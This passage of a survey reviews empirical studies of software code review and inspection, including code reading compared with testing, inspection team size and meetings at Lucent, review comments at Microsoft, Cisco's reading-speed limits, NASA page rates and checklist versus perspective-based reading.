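The professionals preferred functional testing, which they mostly used in their own work, because they believed it was the most effective method, but they got better results with code reading.

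### Earlier experiments and replications

Basili and Selby took their database program from an experiment by Hetzel and their text program from one by Myers. Kamsties and Lott later repeated the comparison with new programs. *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (Lott and Rombach, 1996) describes all of these experiments side by side. Later experiments include those in *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques* (Roper, Wood and Miller, 1997) and *Functional testing, structural testing, and code reading* (Juristo and Vegas, 2003).

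| Experiment | People | Who found more |
|---|---|---|
| Hetzel, 1976 | 39 students and professionals | Testers |
| Myers, 1978 | 59 IBM developers | No significant difference |
| Basili and Selby, 1982 | 29 students | Readers and functional testers, about equally |
| Basili and Selby, 1983 | 13 students | No significant difference |
| Basili and Selby, 1984 | 32 professionals | Readers |
| Kamsties and Lott, 1995 | 50 students | No significant difference |
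| Roper and colleagues, 1997 | 47 students | Broadly similar |
| Juristo and Vegas, second experiment | 46 students | Testers |

The 1984 group is the only one in which readers clearly beat both kinds of testers. Basili and Selby suggested that Hetzel's readers did worse because they used a different reading method, but Lott and Rombach describe a very similar one. Hetzel's readers described the smallest pieces of code first, combined those descriptions into a specification and compared it with the official one. A lack of practice could have been the problem, since Hetzel's subjects were introduced to the methods but didn't try them out before the experiment.

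Myers compared individual testers with teams of three reviewers, who prepared alone and then met. The teams found no more defects than a single tester and spent the most time per defect. People found only about a third of the 15 defects in a program of 63 statements. However, Myers assigned people to methods partly by experience rather than at random, and each person used only one method.

Kamsties and Lott were stricter with readers than Basili and Selby were. Readers had to write their own description of the program before they could see the official specification. Both readers and testers also had to locate the cause of each problem they reported. Readers were slow to find problems but then needed very little extra time to locate the cause. Functional testers were still the fastest overall.

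The results from Juristo and Vegas look worst for code reading, at least partly because of their scoring method. According to Vallespir, Moreno and colleagues, in *Towards a Framework to Compare Formal Experiments that Evaluate Testing Techniques*, a tester got credit for writing a test that could detect a defect, even if the tester didn't notice anything wrong in the output.

*Determining the effectiveness of three software evaluation techniques through informal aggregation*, by Olorisade, Vegas and Juristo, combined eight student experiments from Spain and Uruguay that took a similar approach, six of which included reading. Depending on the program, readers found an average of 40 to 60 percent of the defects, while the two kinds of testing exposed 74 to 86 percent. If the testers had noticed only 70 percent of the defects their tests exposed, as in Basili and Selby's experiment, they would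 have found about 52 to 60 percent. Testing would still have been ahead on two of the three programs, but by much less.

Spelling mistakes in messages show how much the scoring can matter. In the experiments that Olorisade and colleagues combined, testers scored almost 90 percent on these mistakes and readers about 20 percent. In Basili and Selby's study, testers had to notice and report the mistake themselves. They found it 8 percent of the time, and readers found it 17 percent. The programs were different, but it's unlikely that one group of students was ten times better at spotting spelling mistakes.

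Later experiments gave mixed support to Basili and Selby's results for particular defect types. Roper and colleagues also found that the best method depends on the program and its defects, and that the methods were much more effective in combination. But in the experiments from Spain and Uruguay, structural testing was about as good as functional testing for every defect type, including missing conditions. The structural testers in those experiments had to cover every branch of the code, which is stricter than running every statement, and they also benefited from the scoring. The defect classification had no category for interface defects, so these experiments provide no evidence on the type for which Basili and Selby's readers had the clearest advantage.

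The evidence that people overlook defects in their own test output is more consistent. Hetzel's subjects noticed only about half of the failures that their tests revealed, and Myers also reported that testers overlooked many. The overall detection rate has been fairly stable too, with people finding about half of the defects on average in both Basili and Selby's experiment and Kamsties and Lott's. Individuals varied a great deal. In Basili and Selby's experiment, some people found no defects in a program and others found as many as eight.

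### Small programs and complete specifications

Detection rates from these experiments are probably higher than a reviewer would achieve on a large system. The professionals spent an average of 2.75 hours on programs that averaged 227 lines, or about 83 lines an hour, which is slower than the 125 lines an hour Fagan suggested for preparing to inspect systems code. The professionals also knew they were in a study of defect detection, and finding defects was their only task.

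The programs were also self-contained. Notes in the code identified which supporting routines people could assume were correct, so nobody had to understand a larger system. A reader who finds a mismatch between two routines in a 147-line program might miss it if one of the routines were in a file they had never opened. The low rate for the database program, which was more than twice as long as any of the others, may be a sign of this. That program could also have had defects that were harder to find, and one program isn't enough to tell.

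The specifications may have helped even more. The one for the list program said what should happen when someone adds a sixth item to a list that can hold only five, or asks for the first item of an empty list. The one for the plotting program required a number instead of an asterisk wherever several points fell in the same place, a feature the programmer had left out. Without the specification, a reader would have had no reason to object to the asterisks. Readers also needed the specification to notice several other omissions, but they could see from the code alone that the database program never checked whether its index was full. Even with the specifications, readers missed 44 percent of the omissions on average.

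The experiment also excluded mistakes in the specifications. A 54 percent detection rate therefore means that readers found about half of the places where the code departed from a specification they could trust. Reviewers who have only a short description of a change must first work out what the code is supposed to do, and the experiment did not measure how often they get that right.

The missing comments, by contrast, would have lowered the rates. Basili and Selby expected readers to do better with helpful comments, especially ones describing what each segment of code was meant to do. The readers also worked alone, whereas Fagan's inspections combined several people's efforts.

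## Team size, meetings and what reviewers report

A second reviewer raises the detection rate only by finding defects that the first one missed. Porter and colleagues tested how much extra reviewers help on the live project at Lucent, where developers wrote more than 55,000 new lines of compiler code. The researchers randomly chose how many people, and which ones, would review each of the 88 pieces of code that came up for inspection over 18 months.

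### The experiment at Lucent

The pieces averaged about 300 lines. Each team had one, two or four reviewers besides the author. Some pieces went to one team, and others went to two teams working separately with no members in common. With two teams, the author either repaired the defects from the first inspection before the second began or waited until both were over. The company usually used one team of four, and the researchers ruled out two teams of four as too expensive.

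The reviewers came mainly from a pool of 11 experienced developers, six of whom were writing the compiler. They had no checklists or special roles. Unlike Fagan's inspectors, they searched for defects while preparing alone. Harvey Siy, then a doctoral student, joined the project to run the experiment and attended 125 of the 130 meetings. He made sure that reviewers' preparation notes included only defects they had noticed before the meeting.

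Because capture-recapture hadn't worked, the researchers compared the arrangements by defects found per thousand non-comment lines. Random assignment should even out differences in the code over many inspections, but this measure can't give the share of existing defects that an inspection found. The median inspection found 12 defects per thousand lines, which would be 80 percent of the total if there were 15 and 20 percent if there were 60.

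The median also fell over time, from 18 defects per thousand lines in the first three months to 10 after that, possibly because developers could test new code more thoroughly once the first part of the compiler was running. Early in 1995 the project stopped using single reviewers, because they found too little, and stopped requiring repairs between inspections, because authors felt they were doing the work twice. Comparisons that involve either practice therefore rest on few inspections, most of them early ones.

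### Two reviewers compared with four

| Arrangements compared | Inspections | Which found more per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer or two | 7 and 26 | Two reviewers |
| Two reviewers or four | 26 and 13 | No significant difference |
| One team of two or two teams of one | 26 and 23 | No significant difference |
| One team of four or two teams of two | 13 and 19 | No significant difference |
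| One team of two or two teams of two | 26 and 19 | No significant difference |

Making repairs between the two inspections didn't help either, compared with other inspections from the same period.

Teams of four reviewers found no more defects than pairs, even though each member found about as many while preparing as each member of a pair did, and reviewers rarely found the same ones. Porter and colleagues noticed that the larger teams rejected more of the issues their members brought to the meeting, and suggested that some of the rejected issues may have been real defects.

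Chance could also explain the result. At the median rate, an inspection of 300 lines found three or four defects. With so few defects and only 13 inspections by teams of four, doubling the team size could have increased the number found by a quarter without the difference being statistically significant. An interim report under the same title, by Porter, Toman and colleagues, shows how much such comparisons can change. After 34 inspections, two teams of two seemed to find over a third more defects than one team of four, but there were only five inspections of one kind and four of the other. The advantage had disappeared by the end of the experiment.

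The effects on effort and delay were clearer. Preparation and meetings took a median of about 22 person-hours per thousand lines, including the author's time, and the hours rose with the number of reviewers. The median inspection took 21 working days from the author's request to the last repair, about half of it before the meeting. Larger teams didn't wait longer to meet. But in the only four inspections where two teams of two worked in sequence with repairs in between, the median wait until the last meeting was 20 days, compared with about 10 for the other arrangements.

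Porter and colleagues suggested cutting the usual team from four reviewers to two. That seems reasonable for a team that works as theirs did, since the smaller team certainly saved hours and any drop in the number of defects found was too small for the experiment to detect.

### Differences between reviewers and between pieces of code

The number of defects found varied widely even among inspections with the same arrangement. In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the same data to find out why. The size of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to and the presence of two particular reviewers explained about half of the variation. Once the model accounted for these, team size, the number of teams and repairs made no significant difference. In *What Makes Inspections Work?*, Porter and Votta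 estimated that the arrangement explained 3 percent of the variation.

They concluded that researchers should work on better ways of reading code instead of reorganising inspections. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the model predicted the number of defects found, not the detection rate. Longer pieces of code usually contain more defects, as do more difficult parts of a compiler. Much of the 50 percent may therefore come from differences in how many defects there were to find.

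The effect of the two reviewers is more relevant to detection. According to the follow-up's figures, they accounted for about 18 percent of the variation, still far more than the arrangement did. This is probably an overestimate, because the researchers picked these two out of 11 reviewers for how well they fitted the data.

The model may also understate the benefit of a larger team. Larger teams may do better partly because they are more likely to include an exceptional reviewer, but the model counts that advantage as an effect of the individual rather than of team size. If four people are chosen at random from a pool of 11, any given reviewer has a 36 percent chance of being included, compared with 9 percent if only one is chosen. One of the two influential reviewers, apparently among the best in the pool, never happened to review a piece alone, which may partly explain the poor results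 of single reviewers.

### How many reported issues were defects

Only 13 percent of the issues reviewers raised while preparing were true defects, which the researchers defined as problems that would make the program violate its requirements or design, or run inefficiently. About half of the issues were false alarms, and most of the rest concerned coding style or ease of maintenance.

The teams rejected about 26 percent of these issues at their meetings. Of the issues they recorded there, including new ones, 18 percent were true defects, 60 percent led to changes in readability or style, and 22 percent needed no change. The researchers sorted the recorded issues using the author's repair records and interviews with the author, so a defect that the author wrongly dismissed would have been counted as a false alarm.

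Some reviewers raised few issues of any kind, others raised many that the team rejected, and others wrote mostly about style. The number of true defects per inspection fell as the project went on, but the total number of issues did not, so a manager who judged reviews by the number of comments would have missed the decline.

### Whether meetings find new defects

Fagan expected teams to find most errors in the meeting. Researchers later measured the meeting gain, the share of errors found in an inspection that nobody had noticed before the meeting. Lawrence Votta, studying design inspections at AT&T in 1993, put it at about 5 percent. Humphrey had given an average of 25 percent in a 1989 book on managing software development, and the Lucent figure was 30 percent.

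Porter and colleagues suggested that people might prepare more thoroughly for design inspections, or that the larger teams in those inspections left fewer defects to find at the meeting. McCarthy, Porter and colleagues found another reason when they talked to developers for *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*. Some developers looked for defects before the meeting and used it to report them. Others read the code beforehand only to become familiar with it, and looked for defects at the meeting. Meeting gains were high when certain people were on the team. A high meeting gain may therefore mean only that reviewers waited until the meeting to look for defects.

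McCarthy and colleagues also examined the notes from the Lucent meetings. In the 40 percent of inspections with usable notes, only 30 percent of the meeting gains came from a visible group discussion. The notes can't rule out that something said early in a meeting helped a reviewer spot a defect much later. Still, many of the gains may have come just from looking at the code a second time, which reviewers could have done at their desks.

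To test this, researchers had teams review requirements documents in two phases. In some teams, members read the document to understand it and then met to find defects. In others, members searched for defects individually and then met, and in a third group they searched individually both times. Porter and Votta report that, among 21 graduate students and 27 professionals, the teams that never met found the most defects. The first individual search went about equally well whether or not a meeting followed, but in the second phase, searching individually again turned up more new defects than meeting did.

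Johnson and Tjahjono (1998), in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*, compared reviews with and without meetings in 24 groups of three. Reviews with meetings took more effort, and groups didn't find significantly more defects in them. Meetings did reduce false alarms, and participants preferred reviews that included them.

A meeting can also lose defects that reviewers found beforehand, if the team doesn't record them. In an earlier experiment by Porter and others, graduate students inspected requirements, and these losses cancelled out the gains from meetings, which were about as small as Votta's. The Lucent researchers assumed that their teams had rejected few real defects but couldn't check this, so the filtering that removes false alarms could also lower the detection rate.

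Lucent later tried inspections without meetings. Its developers used HyperCode, a web-based system that let reviewers see one another's comments almost immediately and let authors start repairs before the review ended. In Porter and Votta's early results, inspections took about 25 percent less time, with no apparent loss of effectiveness.

### Comments in modern code review

Code reviewers at Microsoft used a program called CodeFlow to attach comments to the lines of a proposed change, and the change's author replied in writing. Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers there for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, and 44 percent gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. Bacchelli and Bird also sorted 570 comments from 200 review discussions. Only 14 percent were about defects, while 29 percent proposed improvements such as clearer code or the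 removal of unused lines. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned the program's logic, mostly simple mistakes such as a wrong condition, and 6 concerned high-level problems.

The sample included only discussions with at least two comments. It would have missed a defect that a reviewer pointed out and the author fixed without replying, so the true share of comments about defects could be higher.

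Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, reported a similar figure from Microsoft, where about 15 percent of comments indicated a possible defect and at least half were about keeping the code easy to maintain. Their two-page summary of a talk doesn't explain how they chose or classified the comments.

The 15 percent is the share of review comments that are about defects. People sometimes cite it as evidence that code review misses most defects, but it doesn't measure what fraction of the defects in the code reviewers find. Suppose a change contains four defects. A reviewer who writes 20 comments, 3 of which identify different defects, has a 15 percent share of defect comments and a 75 percent detection rate. Another reviewer who writes two comments, one of them about a defect, has a 50 percent share but a 25 percent detection rate.

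The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* makes the same objection and adds that if reviews averaged four comments each, more than half of them would have included one about a defect. That doesn't quite follow, because four comments at 15 percent give an average of 0.6 defect comments per review, but some reviews could have several and many could have none. The main objection is still right, because the share of comments about defects would stay low even if reviewers found every defect, as long as they also wrote a lot about style.

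True defects made up 18 percent of the issues recorded at the Lucent inspection meetings, a share similar to Microsoft's. The counts aren't equivalent, since Microsoft's included possible defects and individual comments in a discussion. But the low share at Microsoft isn't evidence that modern review finds fewer defects than formal inspection.

Bacchelli and Bird suspected that reviewers reported mostly small defects because they didn't understand the changes well enough to find deeper ones. Programmers told them that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review, and 82 percent said that people who knew the files gave different feedback. These are opinions, but Czerwonka and colleagues reported a related pattern in review comments. Programmers whose code was reviewed considered 33 percent of the comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the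 code, and about 67 percent by the reviewer's third review of it. A useful comment needn't be about a defect, so this doesn't show that the detection rate doubled.

### Review coverage and defects after release

Another approach is to check whether code that received more review had fewer defects later. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software*, studied two releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and one each of VTK and ITK, which process images. For each component (a directory of code), they calculated the share of recent changes that had been reviewed and counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release.

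Their statistical models allowed for other likely influences, such as a component's size, its earlier defects and how many people had worked on it. Components with more review coverage tended to have fewer defects, but the relationship was significant in only two of the four releases, Qt 5.0.0 and VTK. The raw counts are also mixed.

| Release | Fully reviewed components that had defects | Other components that had defects |
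|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

In ITK, fully reviewed components were more likely to have defects than the others. Reviewers had covered 344 of ITK's 352 changes, so many of the other components may have had no recent changes and therefore few new defects. The largest difference in favour of review was in Qt 5.1.0, but coverage did not significantly improve the model for that release once the other factors were included.

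McIntosh and colleagues then looked only at fully reviewed components, to see whether the way people reviewed them was linked to defects. VTK had too few to analyse. In the other three releases, components had more defects when a larger share of their changes had no discussion. In Qt 5.0.0, self-approval was also linked to defects. The model predicted five defects after release for an otherwise typical component in which at least 84 percent of the changes had no approval except their own author's. The researchers rounded every prediction up to a whole number, so small differences can look larger than they are.

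These results fit the idea that careful review catches defects that token review misses, but carelessly reviewed code may also be neglected in other ways. Several of the Qt components with little discussion existed mainly to keep older programs working, and the researchers thought developers might have turned their attention to newer features. Those developers may also have tested the older components less.

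## Reading speed and the amount of code

The usual advice for careful reviews is to cover no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. That pace is two to four times as fast as the one Fagan suggested for systems code. This version of the advice comes from Smart Bear Software, which sells a code review tool, and is based mainly on reviews by one customer, Cisco. Other toolmakers have passed it on. Atlassian, for example, repeats the limit of 200 to 400 lines and credits Cisco with identifying it.

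### The Cisco reviews

Over ten months ending in 2006, 50 Cisco developers on three continents reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, an audio and video conferencing system, before adding it to the shared code. They used the vendor's tool, which recorded the lines, hours and defects for each review. In an article on the website CM Crossroads, the vendor reported a total of 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines. The average was 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the recommended maximum, though a few very large reviews could have raised it substantially.

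The company didn't fully trust the defects logged in the tool, so it picked 300 reviews at random and counted defects by reading the discussions. A defect was any change to the code that wouldn't have happened without the review. This presumably includes changes to style and readability, which outnumbered true defects at the Lucent meetings by more than three to one. The sampled reviews found an average of 32 defects per thousand lines, but 61 percent of the reviews found none. The mikeconley.ca blog post *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* summarises the company's full account.

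The 200-line limit comes from a chart of defects found per thousand lines against the number of lines reviewed. Reviews of fewer than 200 lines often found defects at several times the average rate, and the rate dropped sharply for longer reviews. The company took this to mean that reviewers become less effective when they have more code to review.

But the number of defects found per thousand lines will fall as reviews cover more code, even if reviewers find the same number every time. In this invented example, each review finds two defects.

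| Lines reviewed | Defects found | Found per thousand lines | Detection rate if the code has 4 defects per 100 lines | Detection rate if every change has 4 defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 2 | 10 | 25% | 50% |
| 400 | 2 | 5 | 13% | 50% |
| 800 | 2 | 2.5 | 6% | 50% |

The third column drops steeply, as Cisco's chart does, and is consistent with both of the last two columns. The reviewers of the longest change missed almost everything if defects increase in proportion to length, but did as well as the other reviewers if every change contains four defects. Real changes probably fall in between. A very long change may consist mostly of code that someone moved or renamed, and *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* (Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues, 1999) cites evidence that larger pieces of code have fewer defects for their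 size.

Reviews of small changes can also produce extreme defect densities by chance. One defect found in a 10-line change counts as 100 per thousand lines, and a reviewer would have to find 100 defects in a 1,000-line change to match that.

### The speed limit and the 70 to 90 percent claim

The chart behind the speed limit has a similar problem, because the number of lines enters into both of its measures. Speed is lines per hour and density is defects per line, so

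defects per line = defects per hour ÷ lines per hour.

The company reported that reviewers found about the same number of defects per hour whatever the size of the review, and told teams to expect around 15. Individual reviews must have varied a lot, since most of those in the sample found no defects. If the average is 15 an hour, a reviewer who covers 150 lines an hour will find 100 defects per thousand lines, one who covers 500 will find 30, and one who covers 1,000 will find 15.

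At a steady 15 defects an hour, density equals the overall average of 32 when the reviewer covers about 470 lines an hour, which is close to the threshold the company found. Reviewers slower than 400 lines an hour had above-average densities, and 87 percent of the reviews faster than 450 had below-average ones. The threshold may therefore be just the point where density falls below the average, rather than a speed at which reviewers suddenly start to miss more. Laitenberger and colleagues warn about the same problem in an earlier study of code inspections, which used size on both sides of its equation.

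A steady number of defects found per hour would still be a good reason to read slowly if the extra time leads reviewers to find more defects. But finding more defects could also make a review longer, and so make it look slower, because reviewers need time to describe and discuss each one.

Smart Bear's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, a white paper, tells readers to expect a review of 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes to find 70 to 90 percent of the defects. SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review*, a later web page, repeats the figure. Neither gives a count of the defects that the reviews missed, and the white paper defines defect density as the number found, "not how many there are". Finding 32 defects per thousand lines would be a detection rate of 70 to 90 percent if the code had contained between 36 and 46 per thousand lines, but 40 percent if it had contained 80.

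The company also interpreted low defect density in two opposite ways. In long reviews, it took low density as a sign that reviewers were missing defects. In about 15 percent of the reviews, authors had added notes explaining their changes to the reviewers, and these reviews found hardly any defects. The company concluded that the authors must have removed the defects while writing the notes.

The study considered whether the notes had made reviewers complacent, so that they checked only what the author pointed out. It examined 300 of these reviews and found reviewers disputing the notes and asking about other parts of the code. This is some evidence that they were paying attention, but it doesn't show how many defects they missed. From personal experience, the blogger still thought the notes had made reviewers less critical.

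### Programmers who reviewed their own code

To measure how the detection rate changes with reading speed, researchers need to know how many defects reviewers missed. The Personal Software Process, a training course for programmers, provides that count. Participants write a series of small programs and log every defect, including when they introduced it and when they removed it. In later assignments, they also review their own design and code before compiling. The total number of defects is the number they found in review plus the number found later, mostly in compiling and testing.

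In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two datasets from the course, covering 371 and 246 programs. Participants who read at the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or slower found nearly two thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews. Reading speed still made a significant difference after Kemerer and Paulk controlled for developer ability and other parts of the process.

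Paulk's dissertation, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (2005), also uses data from the same course and gives the rates for faster reviews too. The participants used C and C++.

| Type of review | Faster than 200 lines an hour | 200 lines an hour or slower |
|---|---|---|
| Design, C | 48% | 67% |
| Design, C++ | 50% | 57% |
| Code, C | 42% | 52% |
| Code, C++ | 44% | 53% |

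The slower code reviews found a higher share of the defects, by about 10 percentage points. For design reviews, the difference was large for programs in C, but for those in C++ it could be due to chance.

Paulk also estimated the effect of speed without dividing the reviews into two groups. Each extra hour per thousand lines of code was associated with a detection rate 2 to 4 percentage points higher. Slowing from 400 lines an hour to 200 adds 2.5 hours per thousand lines, which would correspond to a gain of 5 to 10 points. Paulk found no clear speed at which results suddenly improved.

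Reading speed was a poor predictor of a single review's outcome. Whether a participant kept to the 200-line limit explained only 2 to 3 percent of the variation in detection rates for code. Many reviews found either all of the defects or none, which happens easily when a small program has only one or two.

Participants also chose their own pace. Paulk measured ability by the number of defects per thousand lines found when a participant tested the first three programs, but that measure won't capture every difference between slow and fast readers. Someone who takes the course seriously may both read slowly and prepare a better checklist, and the checklist could account for the extra defects found.

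The percentages may not apply to colleagues reviewing each other's work. An author reviewing their own code knows what it is supposed to do, which should help, but may see what they meant to write instead of what is there. These reviews also took place before compiling, so errors the compiler would have reported, such as a missing bracket, counted as defects found.

A later version of the course produced broadly similar rates. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (Vallespir and Nichols, 2016) covers the last three programs written by 92 engineers. On average, the engineers found 53 percent of the defects they introduced during design in their design reviews, and 62 percent of those they introduced while coding in their code reviews. Almost a quarter of all defects remained when unit testing began.

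### Industrial inspections

Evidence from working projects is less consistent. Paulk had data on two, the first a pilot in which five programmers built 15 modules. Slower reading was associated with higher detection rates in three of the four types of review, but each comparison covered 14 modules or fewer.

The second project maintained a system that had to be highly reliable, and its records covered 162 code inspections. Inspections that went faster than 250 lines an hour found 72 percent of the known defects, and slower ones found 61 percent. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that slower reading helped. Paulk suggested that the project had so many other checks that a weakness in one hardly mattered. This could explain why customers reported almost no problems, but it doesn't explain why the faster inspections did at least as well as slower ones.

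Inspectors may also have slowed down when the code was difficult. Suppose that reading slowly raises the detection rate from 70 to 80 percent for easy code and from 40 to 50 percent for hard code. If inspectors read all the easy code quickly and all the hard code slowly, they will detect 70 percent of defects in fast inspections and 50 percent in slow ones. Slower reading would look harmful even though it helped with both kinds of code.

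Laitenberger and colleagues tried to separate the effects of preparation time and size, using data on 340 reviews (145 of specifications, 94 of designs and 101 of code) from a Lucent centre in Nuremberg that developed optical networks. In their statistical model, the size of the material affects how long reviewers prepare, and both size and preparation time affect how many defects they find.

Preparation time had a stronger direct effect than size on the number of defects found in all three types of review. For code, its standardised effect was 0.56. Reviews one standard deviation above average in preparation tended to be 0.56 standard deviations above average in defects found (on a logarithmic scale). The direct effect of size was 0.13, which wasn't statistically significant. The effects of preparation and size were 0.77 and 0.11 for specifications, and 0.53 and 0.26 for designs. The median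 code review covered 1,450 lines, far more than the 400-line limit.

These results suggest that giving reviewers enough time matters more for the quality of reviews than keeping each review short. However, the researchers assumed which way the effects ran, and the data would look much the same if reviewers spent longer preparing because they kept finding defects. The model also predicts the number of defects found, which depends on how many there were.

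### Page rates at JPL and NASA

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds unmanned spacecraft, introduced inspections in 1987 and recorded 203 over three years. Only 34 were of code, and the largest group, 92, were of detailed designs. The average inspection had five participants, covered 35 pages and found about 17 defects, 4 of them major. Meetings were limited to two hours, so teams with more pages generally had to go through them faster.

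*An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, by Kelly, Sherif and Hops, showed that inspections covering more pages found fewer defects per page. It concluded that adding pages reduces the number of defects found, but a team that finds 20 defects in 40 pages has found more in total than a team that finds 15 in 20 pages, despite finding fewer per page. The paper's chart also combines different kinds of documents. Requirements had significantly more defects per page than code, so if teams usually covered more pages when they inspected code, the chart would show a decline even if pace had no effect.

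NASA based its rules for planning inspections on data from the early 1990s, and later commissioned a test of whether the rules still held. One rule gives a recommended range of pages to cover per hour. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) covers 2,529 inspections from 81 projects, but only 627 had the data needed to test this rule.

| Date of inspection | Average defects found when the team followed the page-rate rule | Average defects found when it didn't |
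|---|---|---|
| 1994 or earlier | 15.6 (115 inspections) | 7.4 (355 inspections) |
| 1995 or later | 4.4 (23 inspections) | 4.1 (134 inspections) |

In the older inspections, teams that followed the rule found twice as many defects as teams that didn't, but the newer inspections showed no significant difference. The older group may include inspections that NASA used to write the rule, which would make it a weak test of the rule. Only 23 of the newer inspections followed the rule, too few to exclude a moderate benefit.

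In their first analysis, a year earlier, Shull and Seaman had found a benefit in the newer data too. They discovered that some NASA centres had multiplied the length of each meeting by the number of participants. A two-hour meeting of five people was recorded as ten hours, so the team seemed to have read at a fifth of its actual speed. The benefit disappeared when they corrected the figures and used a more suitable statistical test.

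Across the two periods combined, teams that followed the page-rate rule found more defects per page but fewer per hour of work. If pace caused this difference, reviewing more slowly finds more defects but takes more time per defect, so the right speed depends on how much damage a missed defect would do.

None of these studies assigned people a reading speed at random, so they don't prove that slowing a reviewer down raises the detection rate. The course data are the best evidence that it does, because they include the missed defects and partly account for ability. A gain of about 10 points from reading under 200 lines an hour seems plausible for one person with a small program. The evidence for exact cut-offs, such as 400 lines or 500 lines an hour, is much weaker.

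### Fatigue and the one-hour limit

The time limit has the least support of the three. In the CM Crossroads article, the company reasoned that if people shouldn't review more than 400 lines, or go faster than 400 lines an hour, they shouldn't review for more than an hour. That doesn't follow, because someone who reads 400 lines at 200 lines an hour obeys both limits and takes two hours. The company added that concentration is generally known to fade after 60 to 90 minutes, and treated the similarity to its own limit as a sign that its study was credible.

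In NASA's data, the 36 inspections that exceeded its two-hour limit on meetings found an average of 23.6 defects, compared with 7.1 for the 644 that kept to it, and they also found more per page. This doesn't necessarily mean that the limit is wrong, since a meeting may run over because the team has many defects to discuss. Some of the 36 may also have been several shorter meetings that a centre reported as one, although Shull and Seaman had left out any meeting time of more than four hours. The totals also don't show whether the third hour was as productive as the first.

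At Nuremberg, the number of defects found rose with preparation time, but less than proportionally. If it rose with the square root of the time, a team would have to prepare for four times as long to find twice as many defects. Laitenberger and colleagues gave three possible reasons: reviewers get tired, deadlines cut their work short, and the defects left until last are the hardest to find.

They also found that preparation time levelled off as the material got longer. They put this down to fatigue because, from what they knew of the company, a cap on the number of reviewers wasn't a convincing explanation. They didn't measure fatigue, and deadlines could have had the same effect.

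Even a reviewer who never tires will find fewer defects per hour as the review goes on. If there are 20 defects and the reviewer finds half of the remaining ones each hour, they will find 10 in the first hour, 5 in the second and 2 or 3 in the third. To tell whether tiredness makes the decline steeper, researchers would have to give people the same files in different orders and check whether they find fewer defects in a file when it comes last.

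## Checklists and guided reading of code

Reviewers who have enough time still need to decide what to look for. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed expert reviewers reviewing real changes and found that they read opportunistically rather than following a fixed procedure. Other researchers have tried to improve on unguided reading with checklists or step-by-step instructions.

### How guidance changes the search

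A checklist is a set of questions about common mistakes. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, tested a 27-question checklist for C programs. Readers had to check, for example, that every variable had the right type and contained a value before the program used it, that positions in a list stayed within the list's length, and that the code used constants correctly.

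The reader looks for places in the code where each checklist question applies. In the library program, a question about comparisons would lead the reader to "14 days or more". That question wouldn't reveal the missing exemption for children, because there is no line to check. To catch the omission, the checklist would need a broader question about whether the code does everything in the specification.

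Checklists usually draw on past defects, so they can omit kinds of mistakes that nobody has recorded. They also rarely explain how to answer their questions, and they require every reader to check everything.

In perspective-based reading, each reviewer reads the code as someone who will work with it, such as a tester or a maintainer, and follows instructions written for that role. A tester makes up inputs for each routine, traces them through the code by hand, and compares the result with the specification. A maintainer would look for code that will be hard to change later.

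A use case describes one task that someone carries out with the system, such as returning a late book. In use-case reading, the reviewer follows the task from routine to routine and checks that each one responds correctly. Following the task for a child borrower should expose the missing exemption. The reviewer may never look at code that the chosen tasks don't use.

Evidence is mixed on whether checklists work better than unguided reading. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Oladele and Adedayo in which undergraduates with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms. But Akinola and Osofisan, who also studied students, found no significant difference in efficiency.

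### Assigned perspectives at Bosch

Laitenberger and colleagues compared reviewing code from an assigned perspective with reviewing it using a checklist, during training courses for 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom. They did this three times, with 20 developers each time. Every developer reviewed one piece of company code with the checklist and another from the assigned perspective, and half used the perspective first.

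Each of the six pieces of code had 375 to 915 lines and 8 to 16 known defects. The code's author or another experienced developer had planted defects like those that testing usually found. When reviewers reported a real defect that wasn't already known, the researchers added it to the total.

The researchers then combined the findings of pairs of reviewers, leaving out anything the reviewers found only in a meeting. In the perspective pairs, one reviewer was the tester and the other a "code analyst", who summarised each routine and compared the summary with the specification, much as in stepwise abstraction. Pairs found 58 to 78 percent of the defects on average, depending on the method and the run. The differences in the table are calculated from the published effect sizes.

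| Run | Advantage of perspective pairs | Minutes per person, checklist | Minutes per person, perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13 points | 115 | 146 |
| Second | 9 points | 119 | 133 |
| Third | 15 points | 168 | 151 |

The second run's difference could be chance, but the three runs together are strong evidence of an advantage. Extra reading time might explain some of it in the first run, but not in the third, where the perspective readers had their largest advantage and spent slightly less time reading.

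The checklist may have been a weak comparison, since the researchers took its questions from books and existing checklists rather than from Bosch's own defects. The experiment also had no unguided group, so it can't show whether either method improved on the developers' usual reading.

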